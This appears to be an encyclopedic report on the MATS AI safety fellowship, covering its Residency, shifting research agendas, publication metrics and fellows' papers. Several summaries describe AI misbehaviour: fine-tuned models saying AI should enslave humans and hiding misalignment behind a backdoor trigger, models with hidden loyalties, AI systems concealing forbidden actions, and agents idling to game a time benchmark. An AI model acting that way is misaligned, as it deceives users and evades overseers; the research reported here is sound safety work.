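Extension fellows are usually completing work they began under a mentor. In August 2026, MATS (2026) announced the Residency, a separate program for experienced researchers with their own research agendas. It lasts 6 to 24 months and will accept up to 30 residents a year, in three intakes.

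Residents will receive $155,000 to $285,000 a year, depending on their seniority, experience and local living costs. The lowest salary is about 1.7 times the extension stipend for a full year. MATS also offers benefits, computing with no preset limit and up to $25,000 for relocation. Residents can use offices in London, Berkeley and Washington, DC, and must work in person at least a third of the time.

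The Residency has three tracks, which MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* (2026) describes in detail:

- **Bridge** is mainly for accomplished people moving into AI safety from other fields, such as machine learning professors, diplomats and cybersecurity experts. It lasts 6 to 24 months. Newcomers begin with an orientation week, and residents get help with finding jobs and referral letters. MATS also invites its own alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier lab, which was the difficulty many fellows had in 2024.
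- **Anchor** offers a staff research position of one to two years to people who want to pursue long-term research without doing a PhD or becoming a manager. After 12 months, residents who are making strong progress get a detailed review to guide their second year.
- **Incubation** is for individuals or teams starting a new research agenda or organization, and lasts 6 to 24 months. Applicants submit a plan for their first 90 days and explain what evidence would make them change course or stop. MATS will help residents raise money and launch their project, or close it down in an orderly way.

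A resident has no mentor to set or approve the project. MATS's *How it works* describes research blocks, typically of 12 weeks. At the end of each block, the resident submits the work completed, the evidence produced and the goals for the next block, and a panel of MATS staff and advisors reviews the submission. The advisors come from organizations such as UK AISI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and residents decide when to consult them between reviews.

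The advisors can recommend whether MATS should continue supporting a project, so residents depend on their approval. MATS calls the advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight," but that is true only of the day-to-day work. MATS wants residents to take on questions that need years of work and says they should be able to take risks, but requiring reviewable evidence every 12 weeks could push them toward safer projects. MATS staff on the panel will both support and evaluate residents, a combination that Kidd warned against in 2022.

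It is not entirely clear how senior applicants need to be. In its August announcement, MATS asked for a substantial body of work, but it also says that applicants need no PhD, extensive publication record or background in AI safety (MATS, 2026). The Anchor track is the most confusing case, because MATS describes it as a track for researchers who already know AI safety well, yet according to the application instructions, experience in the field is unnecessary. MATS probably wants evidence of excellent work of any kind, since it also accepts confidential work if referees can vouch for it.

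The application also asks what people would do if they did not get a place, which gives MATS some information about how much difference the Residency would make. Kidd has said this is not the basis for choosing fellows. MATS advises anyone whose main problem is money or computing to consider a grant instead.

Applications for the first intake closed on 31 October 2026. MATS planned to announce initial decisions by the end of November, hold interviews and paid work tests in the first week of December, and make offers by the end of the year. The first residents are due to start in early 2027, so there are no results yet. The next application window opens in March 2027.

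## How the research agendas of the streams have shifted

In the winter of 2021–22, everyone in the program worked on alignment theory. By autumn 2026, a fellow could study the inner workings of language models, forecast the pace of AI progress or plan defenses against engineered pathogens. Mentor lists and MATS's own counts record most of the changes in between. The reasons for them are harder to establish, because MATS has explained only some of its choices.

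### From theory to a wide mix, 2021 to 2023

The trial's only agenda was Evan Hubinger's, which concerned how a trained AI system could come to pursue goals its makers did not intend. The first open cohort, in the summer of 2022, added other theorists, including John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong.

The range of agendas widened sharply the following winter, when MATS announced 17 mentors and several streams. Some mentors worked on the mathematics of agent foundations, including Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar, who ran a stream on "consequentialist cognition", meaning thought that chooses actions by their expected results. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope worked on shard theory, which holds that training gives a system many small drives, each triggered by particular situations, instead of one overall goal. Jesse Clifton studied cooperative AI, or how AI systems acting for different people could avoid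 costly conflicts. Neel Nanda worked on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe what the components of a trained network compute. Beth Barnes and Owain Evans worked on evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, especially anything dangerous.

Only five of the 17 (Turner, Hubinger, Clifton, Nanda and Vanessa Kosoy) were also mentors a year later. Wentworth, Soares and Hebbar were not, so theory lost several of its main representatives. Some mentors stayed but changed what they worked on. Hubinger had taught alignment theory in the trial, but by 2024 Kidd was citing his work as an example of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended.

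### Interpretability at its height

MATS counted ten research agendas among its winter 2023–24 mentors. They included concept-based interpretability, which looks for where a network represents ideas that people recognize, and scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Mentors also worked on provable AI safety, which aims for mathematical guarantees about a system's behavior, and one stream studied how AI systems could be used for hacking. Kidd described the cohort as the most dominated by empirical research, which in this field mostly means experiments on real models.

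Interpretability was the largest area, and by Kidd's figures 44% of fellows worked on it. It featured in 52% of the talks at the closing symposium and took up the whole first day. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of the talks. The share of talks was higher than the share of fellows, probably because people in other streams also used interpretability methods.

Nanda, a popular mentor, accounted for much of this. Ten of his trainees went on to the research phase that winter, making up 16% of the cohort and more than a third of the roughly 28 interpretability fellows. The program's mix of research therefore depended heavily on how many places MATS gave his stream.

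MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was overrepresented and planned to reduce its share in the next cohort. It also planned to increase the shares of evaluations, scalable oversight and control, and to add mentors in AI governance.

### Five tracks in 2024–25

For the winter of 2024–25, MATS sorted its mentors into five tracks: oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, governance and strategy, and agency. The agency track broadly covered research on ideal agents, how they interact and how one agent can be aligned with another. It combined agent foundations, cooperative AI, shard theory and value learning, the study of how a system could learn what people want.

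The table compares that cohort's mentors with the previous winter's fellows. Counts by track are available for only some categories, so the table combines the rest.

| Research area | Fellows, Winter 2023–24 | Mentor applicants, Winter 2024–25 | Accepted mentors, Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 28% (24 of 87) | 18% (7 of 38) |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 21% (18 of 87) | 29% (11 of 38) |
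| Everything else | 39% | 52% (45 of 87) | 53% (20 of 38) |

For Winter 2023–24, "everything else" consists of evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous abilities (18%), agent foundations (8%), formal verification (3%), and another 10% that Kidd did not break down. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. For Winter 2024–25, "everything else" consists of the evaluations, governance and agency tracks.

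The fall in interpretability from 44% to 18% is overstated, because the first figure is a share of fellows and the second a share of mentors. In winter 2024–25, interpretability had a larger share of fellows than of mentors, while governance had a smaller one. The selection round also reduced interpretability. If MATS had accepted mentor applicants in every area at its average rate, it would have taken ten or eleven in interpretability instead of seven, and eight in oversight and control instead of eleven. Evaluations also gained, and MATS had planned all three changes after the previous winter.

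### Seven tracks in 2026

MATS has since replaced these tracks with broader ones, which makes later comparisons even harder. Most of what it called interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control in 2024 now falls under Empirical. About four in five of the applicants who reached mentors for Summer 2026 were in that track, but this figure covers applicants rather than fellows, and applicants could be in several tracks at once. The labels also changed during 2026. MATS had a Compute Infrastructure track in the summer, but by the autumn it had dropped that track and listed a Systems Security track.

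The Theory track continues the oldest part of the program and suits mathematical work such as that of the Alignment Research Center. The center aims to explain neural networks, which is close to the aim of interpretability, so the same stream could have been labeled differently in an earlier cohort. Policy & Governance and Strategy & Forecasting were a single track in 2024. In one Autumn 2026 stream on forecasting and governance, fellows build on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, by writing further scenarios or looking for ways to influence the key decisions in it.

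Biosecurity was new that autumn, and its streams connect to the rest of the program through AI. Fellows in the stream on physical defenses mainly study protective equipment and shelters, but they can also study how an AI system might use biological weapons to seize power. Another stream compares the value of measures such as early detection and medical treatments if AI makes such weapons easier to build. A third is open to fellows who want to build safeguards into AI tools for biology. MATS announced the Biosecurity track and the new Founder & Field-Building track without giving a reason for either. AI models' growing ability to help with biology and the availability of mentors are both plausible reasons for adding Biosecurity, but there is no public evidence to decide between them.

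Pranjal Garg, an outside researcher, tried to get around the problem of changing labels by tagging projects and mentor streams with research themes. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2 December 2026), Garg collected them from the public lists of MATS and three similar programs (SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp). Garg had been applying for research positions in AI safety and regarded each project as a senior researcher's bet on what matters. The tags were meant to show which themes the field as a whole was prioritizing.

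Tagging programs by one scheme allows a fairer comparison than using their own track names. Tagging the mentor lists from every MATS cohort the same way could also produce a consistent history of its research agendas. However, this method counts small and large streams equally unless the lists give their sizes, and the lists describe what mentors intended, which may differ from what fellows ended up doing.

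### Who was willing to mentor

MATS can only offer agendas that somebody will supervise, and governance is the clearest example. In the winter of 2022–23, MATS supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but both declined to take fellows beyond the training stage. For the summer of 2023, it approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and one was interested. It tried again for the following winter, with little success. It then wrote to 25 people about the next two cohorts, and seven expressed interest. By spring 2024, it had four governance mentors for the summer.

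Kidd suggested two explanations. Other fellowships, such as those run by RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were already attracting much of the available talent. Some policy researchers might also have avoided a program with "alignment" in its name and close ties to Berkeley's rationalist and longtermist communities. These are reasonable guesses, but he did not report asking the people who turned MATS down.

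A commenter who had worked in AI policy thought this understated MATS's responsibility. The commenter argued that MATS chooses both its mentors and its fellows, so their interests are partly a result of its choices. ERA, another fellowship, had given two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Kidd replied that MATS would expand its governance research if it found more strong mentors. The outreach figures support his answer for 2023. It is weaker for later cohorts, because by winter 2024–25 MATS was turning away more than half of its mentor applicants and had much more control over the mix.

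Changes at other organizations also affected the supply of theorists. MIRI had long been a center of agent foundations, but by 2024 it was moving toward technical governance. Kidd said he would have liked several researchers there, including Hebbar, to continue their agent foundations work. MIRI's shift makes it less likely that MATS alone caused the decline in theory, but it does not explain each departure, and MATS has not said which former mentors it rejected and which stopped applying.

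Funding influenced the research agendas indirectly. MATS wrote in 2024 that the number of fellows it could support depended on its funding, which depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. Kidd has said that MATS does not consult its main funder on individual choices, but the program still has a reason to choose mentors its funders will like.

### What employers told MATS in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a username), Jones and other MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others to find out what kinds of researchers the field needed. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours.

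They sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors develop new ideas and link theory to experiments. The examples they gave included Hubinger, Turner and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center.
- Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from each. Ethan Perez was the main example.
- Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful, but their main strength is managing people and projects.

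Demand for these types depended on the kind of employer.

| Employer | What it most wanted |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators, then Amplifiers |
| Organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators, then Connectors |

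The large companies had more experiments waiting than their staff could run. Small organizations usually formed around one Connector's vision and wanted people to carry it out, so they had little use for another Connector. Once an organization approached 20 people, it needed managers. Academics also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than the companies and small organizations did. According to one of the researchers, many interviewees asked for something like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors."

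MATS concluded that it should favor Iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. It also decided to avoid selecting against Amplifiers and to give Connectors time and contact with other researchers, without judging them too much on short-term results. The report added that there were few openings for people doing theory unconnected to current AI technology.

This evidence fits the move from theory to experiments, but the interviews cannot have started it. They took place when the heavily empirical winter 2023–24 cohort was already under way or had just finished, and MATS had chosen that cohort's mentors months earlier. At most, the interviews gave MATS a reason to continue. They also concerned types of people, and a need for Iterators is little evidence of whether those people should work on interpretability or evaluations, since both involve many experiments.

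The analysis also left out governance organizations because there was too little information about them. One reader observed that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, since the answers would hardly reflect demand for people who might start something new. Another reader, citing an update from Anthropic's interpretability team, said management was the most important role the team was hiring for. One of the researchers replied that each manager makes it possible to hire five to ten Iterators, so a team can strongly need managers and still need more Iterators than managers.

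A third reader argued that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably done the easiest projects, so another Iterator will add less. The reply was that interviewees had a large backlog of experiments and that many agendas could each take on more than 100 Iterators if there were enough managers and money. That may well be true of what employers would like, but hiring managers are not neutral judges of whether the experiments are worth doing.

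The researchers warned that their ranking applied only to that moment. AI agents can now do much of the coding and experimentation for which employers wanted Iterators in 2024, so demand may be moving toward people who choose good questions or manage others. However, MATS still gives a lot of weight to technical execution when selecting for the Empirical track.

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, and describes most fellowship teams as empirical too. The figure is one writer's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a program that drew its mentors at random from the field would be mostly empirical without any deliberate shift.

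### A change inside interpretability

Newer evidence on what employers want, from two interpretability teams, shows that an agenda can change a great deal under the same name. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025), written with Nanda, Arthur Conmy and others, reports that over the previous year Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now tried to solve problems that stood directly in the way of advanced AI going well, and chose ones that suited its strengths.

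Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, but now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only a model's text will miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and companies need to find out why.

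The streams have changed in the same way. According to MATS, Nanda's stream in Summer 2026 started from the problems that need solving before human-level AI arrives and used whatever method worked, whether that meant examining a model's internals or simply reading its written reasoning and altering it to see what happens. Conmy's stream tested interpretability techniques on current safety problems and compared them with simpler methods. In 2024, MATS might well have counted some of this work as evaluations or oversight.

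DeepMind's new strategy has a clear route into MATS, because Nanda and Conmy helped write DeepMind's account of it and also supervise MATS fellows. Nanda has also advised MATS on which other mentors to accept. It is unclear how far similar changes at other employers have affected the rest of the program. Employers' preferences probably also reach MATS through the fellows, who want jobs. When 23 fellows named the organizations they most wanted at the career fair in early 2024, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI came top. Kidd attributed this to the agendas the fellows had come to work on, since those companies had leading teams in interpretability and oversight. The commenter from AI policy thought the influence ran both ways, and that some people choose an agenda because the companies hire for it.

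### The committee's wish for variety

MATS's mentor selection partly counteracts this pull. The program accepts some mentor applicants with middling scores to make the research more diverse, which gives less popular agendas a better chance than a simple ranking would. In the discussion below *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that strong Connectors had become a smaller fraction of each cohort as MATS moved from theoretical to empirical mentors. He thought their absolute number had generally risen, because the program had grown and its selection rewarded diversity, but he gave no counts.

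A critic in the same discussion gave a very different account, arguing that MATS had replaced almost all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems of alignment with people working on easy but useless ones. The mentor lists show that many of the early theorists left, but they do not support "almost all", at least if agent foundations counts as a real problem. Abram Demski supervised agent foundations work in Summer 2026, and the Alignment Research Center's mathematical stream ran in both the summer and the autumn.

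The critic and Kidd disagree about what counts as progress. The critic believes that easier problems draw researchers away from the few that matter, so adding experimental streams can do harm even if the theoretical ones remain. Kidd believes that many agendas can usefully absorb more people. Mentor counts cannot settle this disagreement. They also do not show how much the diversity rule achieved, because MATS has not said how many of the 38 mentors in winter 2024–25 were included because of it.

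### The case for founders

Unlike the other tracks, the Founder & Field-Building track is defined by what people want to build, and it has no single research question. Field-builders run programs, offices or networks that bring others into AI safety. Kidd made a general case for founders and field-builders in November 2025, several months before MATS opened the track.

Kidd's main argument concerned growth. Applications from mentors to MATS were rising by a factor of 1.5 a year, and applications from fellows even faster, but the number of researchers in AI safety jobs was growing by a factor of only 1.25. At that rate the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, and Kidd considered making it 10 to 100 times larger in that time. He argued that new organizations and training programs could close this gap, but that hiring individuals one at a time could not.

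He thought there were too few founders partly because people who worry about catastrophic risk tend to be skeptical and cautious, almost the opposite of the temperament needed to start a company. He added that AI safety gave researchers more status, and often better pay and office space, than people who built organizations. He accused funders of sometimes slowing the growth of young organizations on purpose, and blamed the 2022 warnings against building a mass movement for some of that caution.

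Kidd answered the objection that good founders succeed without help by pointing to Y Combinator, a program for new companies that has supported some very successful ones. He also said that without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22, he would have found it hard to make the contacts that helped MATS grow. Neither example shows what would have happened without the help, and Y Combinator selects founders who are already promising.

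Habryka objected that the best AI safety organizations came from people who had written a great deal and developed their own understanding of the problem. He expected that encouraging young people to start something in AI safety would mostly produce companies that sell training environments to the big AI developers, which he thought would probably make things worse. Kidd replied that he knew of two such companies with roots in the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more such companies would follow.

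There were also doubts about whether typical MATS fellows are ready to found an organization. In 2024, Nanda was skeptical of inexperienced researchers who tried to do so and thought it much easier with more experience. Mentors in the winter of 2023–24 judged that 9 of the 56 fellows they assessed could found a new research organization within a year, while 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. One in six is a substantial minority for a separate track, but the figure is a prediction by mentors, and most people who could start an organization never do. Kidd had noted that year that many alumni trying to start projects had great difficulty finding money, which more training would not solve.

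The evidence that Kidd's argument led to the new track is circumstantial. He leads MATS, the track followed his post within a year, and MATS has since announced support for new organizations through the Incubation track of its Residency. But the post recommended podcasts, incubators, networks for founders and dedicated funding, and did not propose a founding track at MATS. The 2024 interviews offer some support for training field-builders, since growing organizations wanted Amplifiers, but the researchers who conducted them deliberately said little about the talent needed to found new organizations. Kidd warned that his post contained many strong opinions with less support than he would have liked, and that as a founder he had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

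## What research the fellows have produced

According to MATS, its fellows have helped write more than 215 publications, with over 17,000 citations in total. MATS reports an organizational h-index of 59, which means that 59 of those publications have at least 59 citations each. Its home page lists slightly higher totals of 220 publications and 19,000 citations, with the same h-index, probably because MATS updates its pages at different times.

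### What the totals count

MATS has not published a rule for which papers count as its own, but it keeps a public list of projects that came out of the program and names the fellows among each paper's authors. A paper can be listed with only one fellow. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found that five leading AI assistants often told users what they wanted to hear, has 19 authors, and Meg Tong is the only fellow among them. On some other papers, most of the authors are fellows. Having once been a fellow does not seem to be enough to be named as one. *AuditBench* (2026) has Sara Price, who was on the extension in 2024, as an author, but MATS lists only two of her co-authors as its fellows. The entry for a November 2026 essay on sharing wealth after AI replaces human labor names no fellow. The totals therefore cover research in which MATS had some part, which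 may be large or small.

| Date | Participants | Publications | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 446 | Over 150 | Over 7,400 | 37 |
| August 2026 | 631 | Over 220 | Over 19,000 | 59 |

The January figures come from the call for Summer 2026 applicants, where MATS also said it had more than 100 mentors. In about seven months, publications rose by less than half, while citations rose to more than two and a half times the earlier total. New papers collect few citations in their first months, so most of the increase must come from older ones. Even so, the jump is very large for such a short time, and MATS may also have added older papers or changed how it counts.

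The h-index of 59 gives a rough idea of how unevenly the citations are spread. The roughly 161 papers outside the top 59 can have at most 59 citations each, or about 9,500 in total. The top 59 must therefore hold at least half of the 19,000 citations, an average of about 160 each. Their real share is probably much higher, because it would be half only if every other paper had exactly 59 citations, and many of those papers came out this year.

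Citations are concentrated in a few papers partly because older papers have had more time to collect them, and partly because researchers tend to cite papers that give them a method to reuse. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) had seven authors, three of them fellows. The team recorded a model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference while the model was writing, which shifted the tone of its output. The method needs no training and only one pair of prompts, so others could easily try it. MATS does not publish citation counts for individual papers, which would show how much of the total comes from a few papers like this one.

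### How many fellows publish

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% reported. Anyone can post there without peer review, so "published" has a broader meaning here than in most sciences.

In MATS's 2025 survey, all ten respondents from winter 2023–24 had published something since the program, and seven had a paper at a leading conference. MATS also tracks alumni publications itself, which provides a check on the survey's bias toward successful alumni. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the following results from that tracker as of May 2026, with each person listed only under the last phase they attended.

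| Cohort and last phase attended | Fellows | Share with a publication | Median publications | Mean citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24, research phase | 26 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| Winter 2023–24, extension | 25 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
| Summer 2024, research phase | 42 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| Summer 2024, extension | 33 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| Winter 2024–25, research phase | 27 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
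| Winter 2024–25, extension | 46 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| Summer 2025, research phase | 21 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Summer 2025, extension | 75 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
| Winter 2026, research phase | 87 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |

The tracker lists publications for 33 of the 51 people (65%) in the winter 2023–24 cohort, while the survey figure was 100%. The survey evidently overstated the cohort's success, although the tracker may also miss some work, especially blog posts.

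Recent cohorts have lower publication rates mainly because they have had less time. The clearest evidence comes from the fellows who stayed on after Summer 2025. Of those who answered the 2025 survey, 33% had published, but by May 2026 the tracker listed publications for 63% of the group. MATS calls the decline across cohorts "largely time-driven" and says the Winter 2026 fellows had had about six months. If that cohort started in January, like earlier winter cohorts, they had had about four. It is too early to tell whether they will catch up with the Summer 2024 group.

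In the tracker's data for the three cohorts from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25, 87 of the 104 fellows who stayed for the extension had published (84%), compared with 59 of the 95 who did not stay (62%). Unlike the gap in the 2025 survey, this one is too large to be chance, though part of it must come from mentors choosing whom to endorse.

These figures look high next to the home page totals of 220 publications for 631 participants, or about one for every three people. Several fellows often share a paper, which lowers the home page ratio, and the tracker may include papers that alumni wrote later without MATS.

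### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the inside of a language model would like each neuron to stand for one thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction, or pattern of activity across many neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an attempt to recover those directions. Hoagy Cunningham, whom MATS lists as the fellow, wrote it with Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey.

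A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns from the activity of the model under study, which itself does not change. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard form. Let h be the list of D numbers that one layer of the model produces at some point in a text. The autoencoder converts h into a much longer list z, with K numbers, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

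z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. Training adjusts the weights W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d, while f and g are simple fixed functions. A common training objective is to minimize

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing h. The second penalizes activity in z, so the autoencoder learns to represent each h with only a few active features. Raising λ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

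Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations (2, 0, 2). If the autoencoder has learned the direction (1, 0, 1), it can rebuild these activations with one feature at strength 2, whereas describing them neuron by neuron takes two nonzero numbers. To find out what the feature means, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or change its strength and see how the model's output changes.

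Cunningham and colleagues used two small open models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Under automated scoring, their features were easier to interpret than directions found by other methods. In a task where the model must work out who receives an object in a sentence, they located the features responsible more precisely than earlier methods had. Training the autoencoders took far less computing than training the language models. They hoped the method would be a step toward "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that could guarantee the model would not, for instance, deceive people.

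Many other researchers took up the method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), a critical survey, cites work that uses it to remove knowledge from models, filter training data, find features specific to one language and improve search. It also cites work on the method's limits, including a paper arguing that some features are not single directions, which would undermine the idea of a simple list of features. The original hope of a complete inventory has faded further since Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks.

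A later MATS project, *AuditBench*, casts doubt on how useful interpretability tools are for finding hidden problems. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent try to uncover them. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that only sent questions to the model.

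### Debate as an aid to weaker judges

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is to have two copies of a system argue for opposite answers, in the hope that this helps a less knowledgeable judge find the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this on questions about long passages of text. Two strong models read the passage and defended different answers over several rounds. The judge, a weaker model or a person, could not read the passage but could see which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. The researchers also swapped the order of the two answers, since a judge may prefer the first one.

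Khan and colleagues found that model judges chose the correct answer out of two 76% of the time after a debate, and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which matters because more capable systems will presumably be more persuasive too.

MATS credits its fellows with contributions to a debate paper that won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). That description matches "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers". Dan Valentine, a co-author, was a fellow under Ethan Perez and now works on AI safety at Anthropic. MATS lists the paper on its Summer 2024 cohort page, but the paper came out in February 2024, so the fellows must have done the work in an earlier cohort.

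The experiment gives good evidence that debate helps judges who lack information. Helping a judge who has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning is harder. A genuine quotation settles some disputes about a story, but there may be no equivalent for disputes about something like a long mathematical argument.

### A narrow flaw that spreads

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning a finished model (training it further) on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects. Tan was the MATS fellow. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user, then asked the models about subjects unrelated to programming. The version based on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time. For example,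 it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so insecure code alone was not the cause, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. The models also behaved differently from "jailbroken" ones, which accept harmful requests from users. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, it was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model, and even those often answered normally. Betley and colleagues left a full explanation to later work.

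John Chen was the fellow on *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a later MATS project that introduces a benchmark for predicting, before training, whether a given dataset will make a given model worse in a particular way, such as more deceptive. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

Leading models did badly when asked directly to forecast what bad behavior training on a dataset would cause. Chen and colleagues got results well above chance by having a language model rate how strongly the dataset encourages a bad behavior, then combining the rating with how common that behavior is and how prone the model already was to it. They also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, which usually improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions but had an unclear effect on open conversation. The forecasts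 are not yet reliable enough to decide what goes into a training set.

### Two projects from October 2026

Michael Ofengenden, a fellow, wrote *AgentTime* with Maksym Andriushchenko. They tested whether AI agents can work for as long as a user asks. They took 222 tasks, including programming and automated research, from 18 sources and added an instruction to each saying how long to work, from about a minute to several days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by a factor of 1.2. If a user asks for an hour, missing by a factor of 2.9 means stopping after about 20 minutes or working for nearly three hours.

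An agent can score well on this test without using the time well. In 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs the researchers reviewed, the agent seemed to finish the task and then deliberately waited. Agents also tended to overestimate how long a task would take them. When the researchers removed information about the time, the agents' later estimates of how long they had worked became about twice as inaccurate. The benchmark is too new to have much of a record, but the question matters in practice to anyone who leaves an agent running for days.

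Tom Kimpson and Emlyn Graham, both fellows, worked with Mauricio Baker on how to verify a possible agreement between countries to limit the training of large models. Inspectors would need a way to check without trusting the people who run the computers. One idea is to measure how much electricity a data center uses.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives a formula for β, the largest amount of hidden computing that power readings cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. Measurements on Nvidia chips gave a worst-case β of 1.16, so the readings could not rule out a hidden workload larger than the machine's declared capacity. The concealment strategies tested in the paper hid at least 0.41 of declared capacity. If inspectors could impose further conditions, such as repeating the declared work, β fell to 0.059.

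Two weeks later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reported a more hopeful result on a narrower question. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use has a rhythm, and the researchers built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of training runs whose operator was not trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of eight ways of hiding training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of runs hidden this way. In small-scale tests, this method also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model.

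The two results are compatible. Power readings reveal little about how much computing has taken place, but they can show that some of it is training. The second result still needs testing in a real data center, where other equipment and workloads may obscure the rhythm.

### How mentors rate the projects

At the end of Summer 2023, MATS asked mentors how strongly they supported continuing each fellow's research, on a scale from 1 (stopping would be fine) through 5 (undecided) to 10 (very disappointed if it stopped). The average was 8.1. Mentors gave 18% of projects a 10 and 28% a 9, and 94% got at least a 7.

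Readers of the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues doubted that the last figure was as good as it sounded. One said that people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the figure might mean only that 6% of projects had failed. Another said that people inflate ratings even when the scale defines 5 as the middle. This reader thought the summary oversold the result, but that 46% of projects scoring 9 or 10 still seemed significant. A MATS mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and had felt uncomfortable going higher without an obvious reason. If other mentors did the same, the scores may be inflated at the bottom of the scale but not at the top.

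Mentors also differ in their standards, as Rocket and colleagues acknowledged, and some did not answer. Many had set or shaped the projects they were rating, so a high score partly reflects confidence in their own ideas. The average was again 8.1 the following winter. When almost every project gets a similar score, the ratings do little to distinguish the best work from the good.

One commenter asked which research and which fellows MATS was most excited about, expecting a few of each to account for most of its impact. MATS answered that it was too early to judge the summer cohort, and that it expected to have more effect by training researchers than through their work during the program. Some mentors told fellows to worry less about results and change direction often, to develop better judgment. The commenter agreed that training mattered more, but argued that original work during the program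 is one of the best signs that the training has succeeded. That is true when the fellow had the idea, but less so when the mentor supplied a ready-made project.

### The charge that most projects are shallow

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has mentored for MATS, criticized the fellows' research more broadly in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*. He had walked around the poster session at the latest program and thought that a large majority of the projects were "shallow" investigations. He accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months and that he had only skimmed the posters, but few projects seemed to him to be heading toward such work. He was looking for people who want to understand how intelligence works, and he did not think many fellows did.

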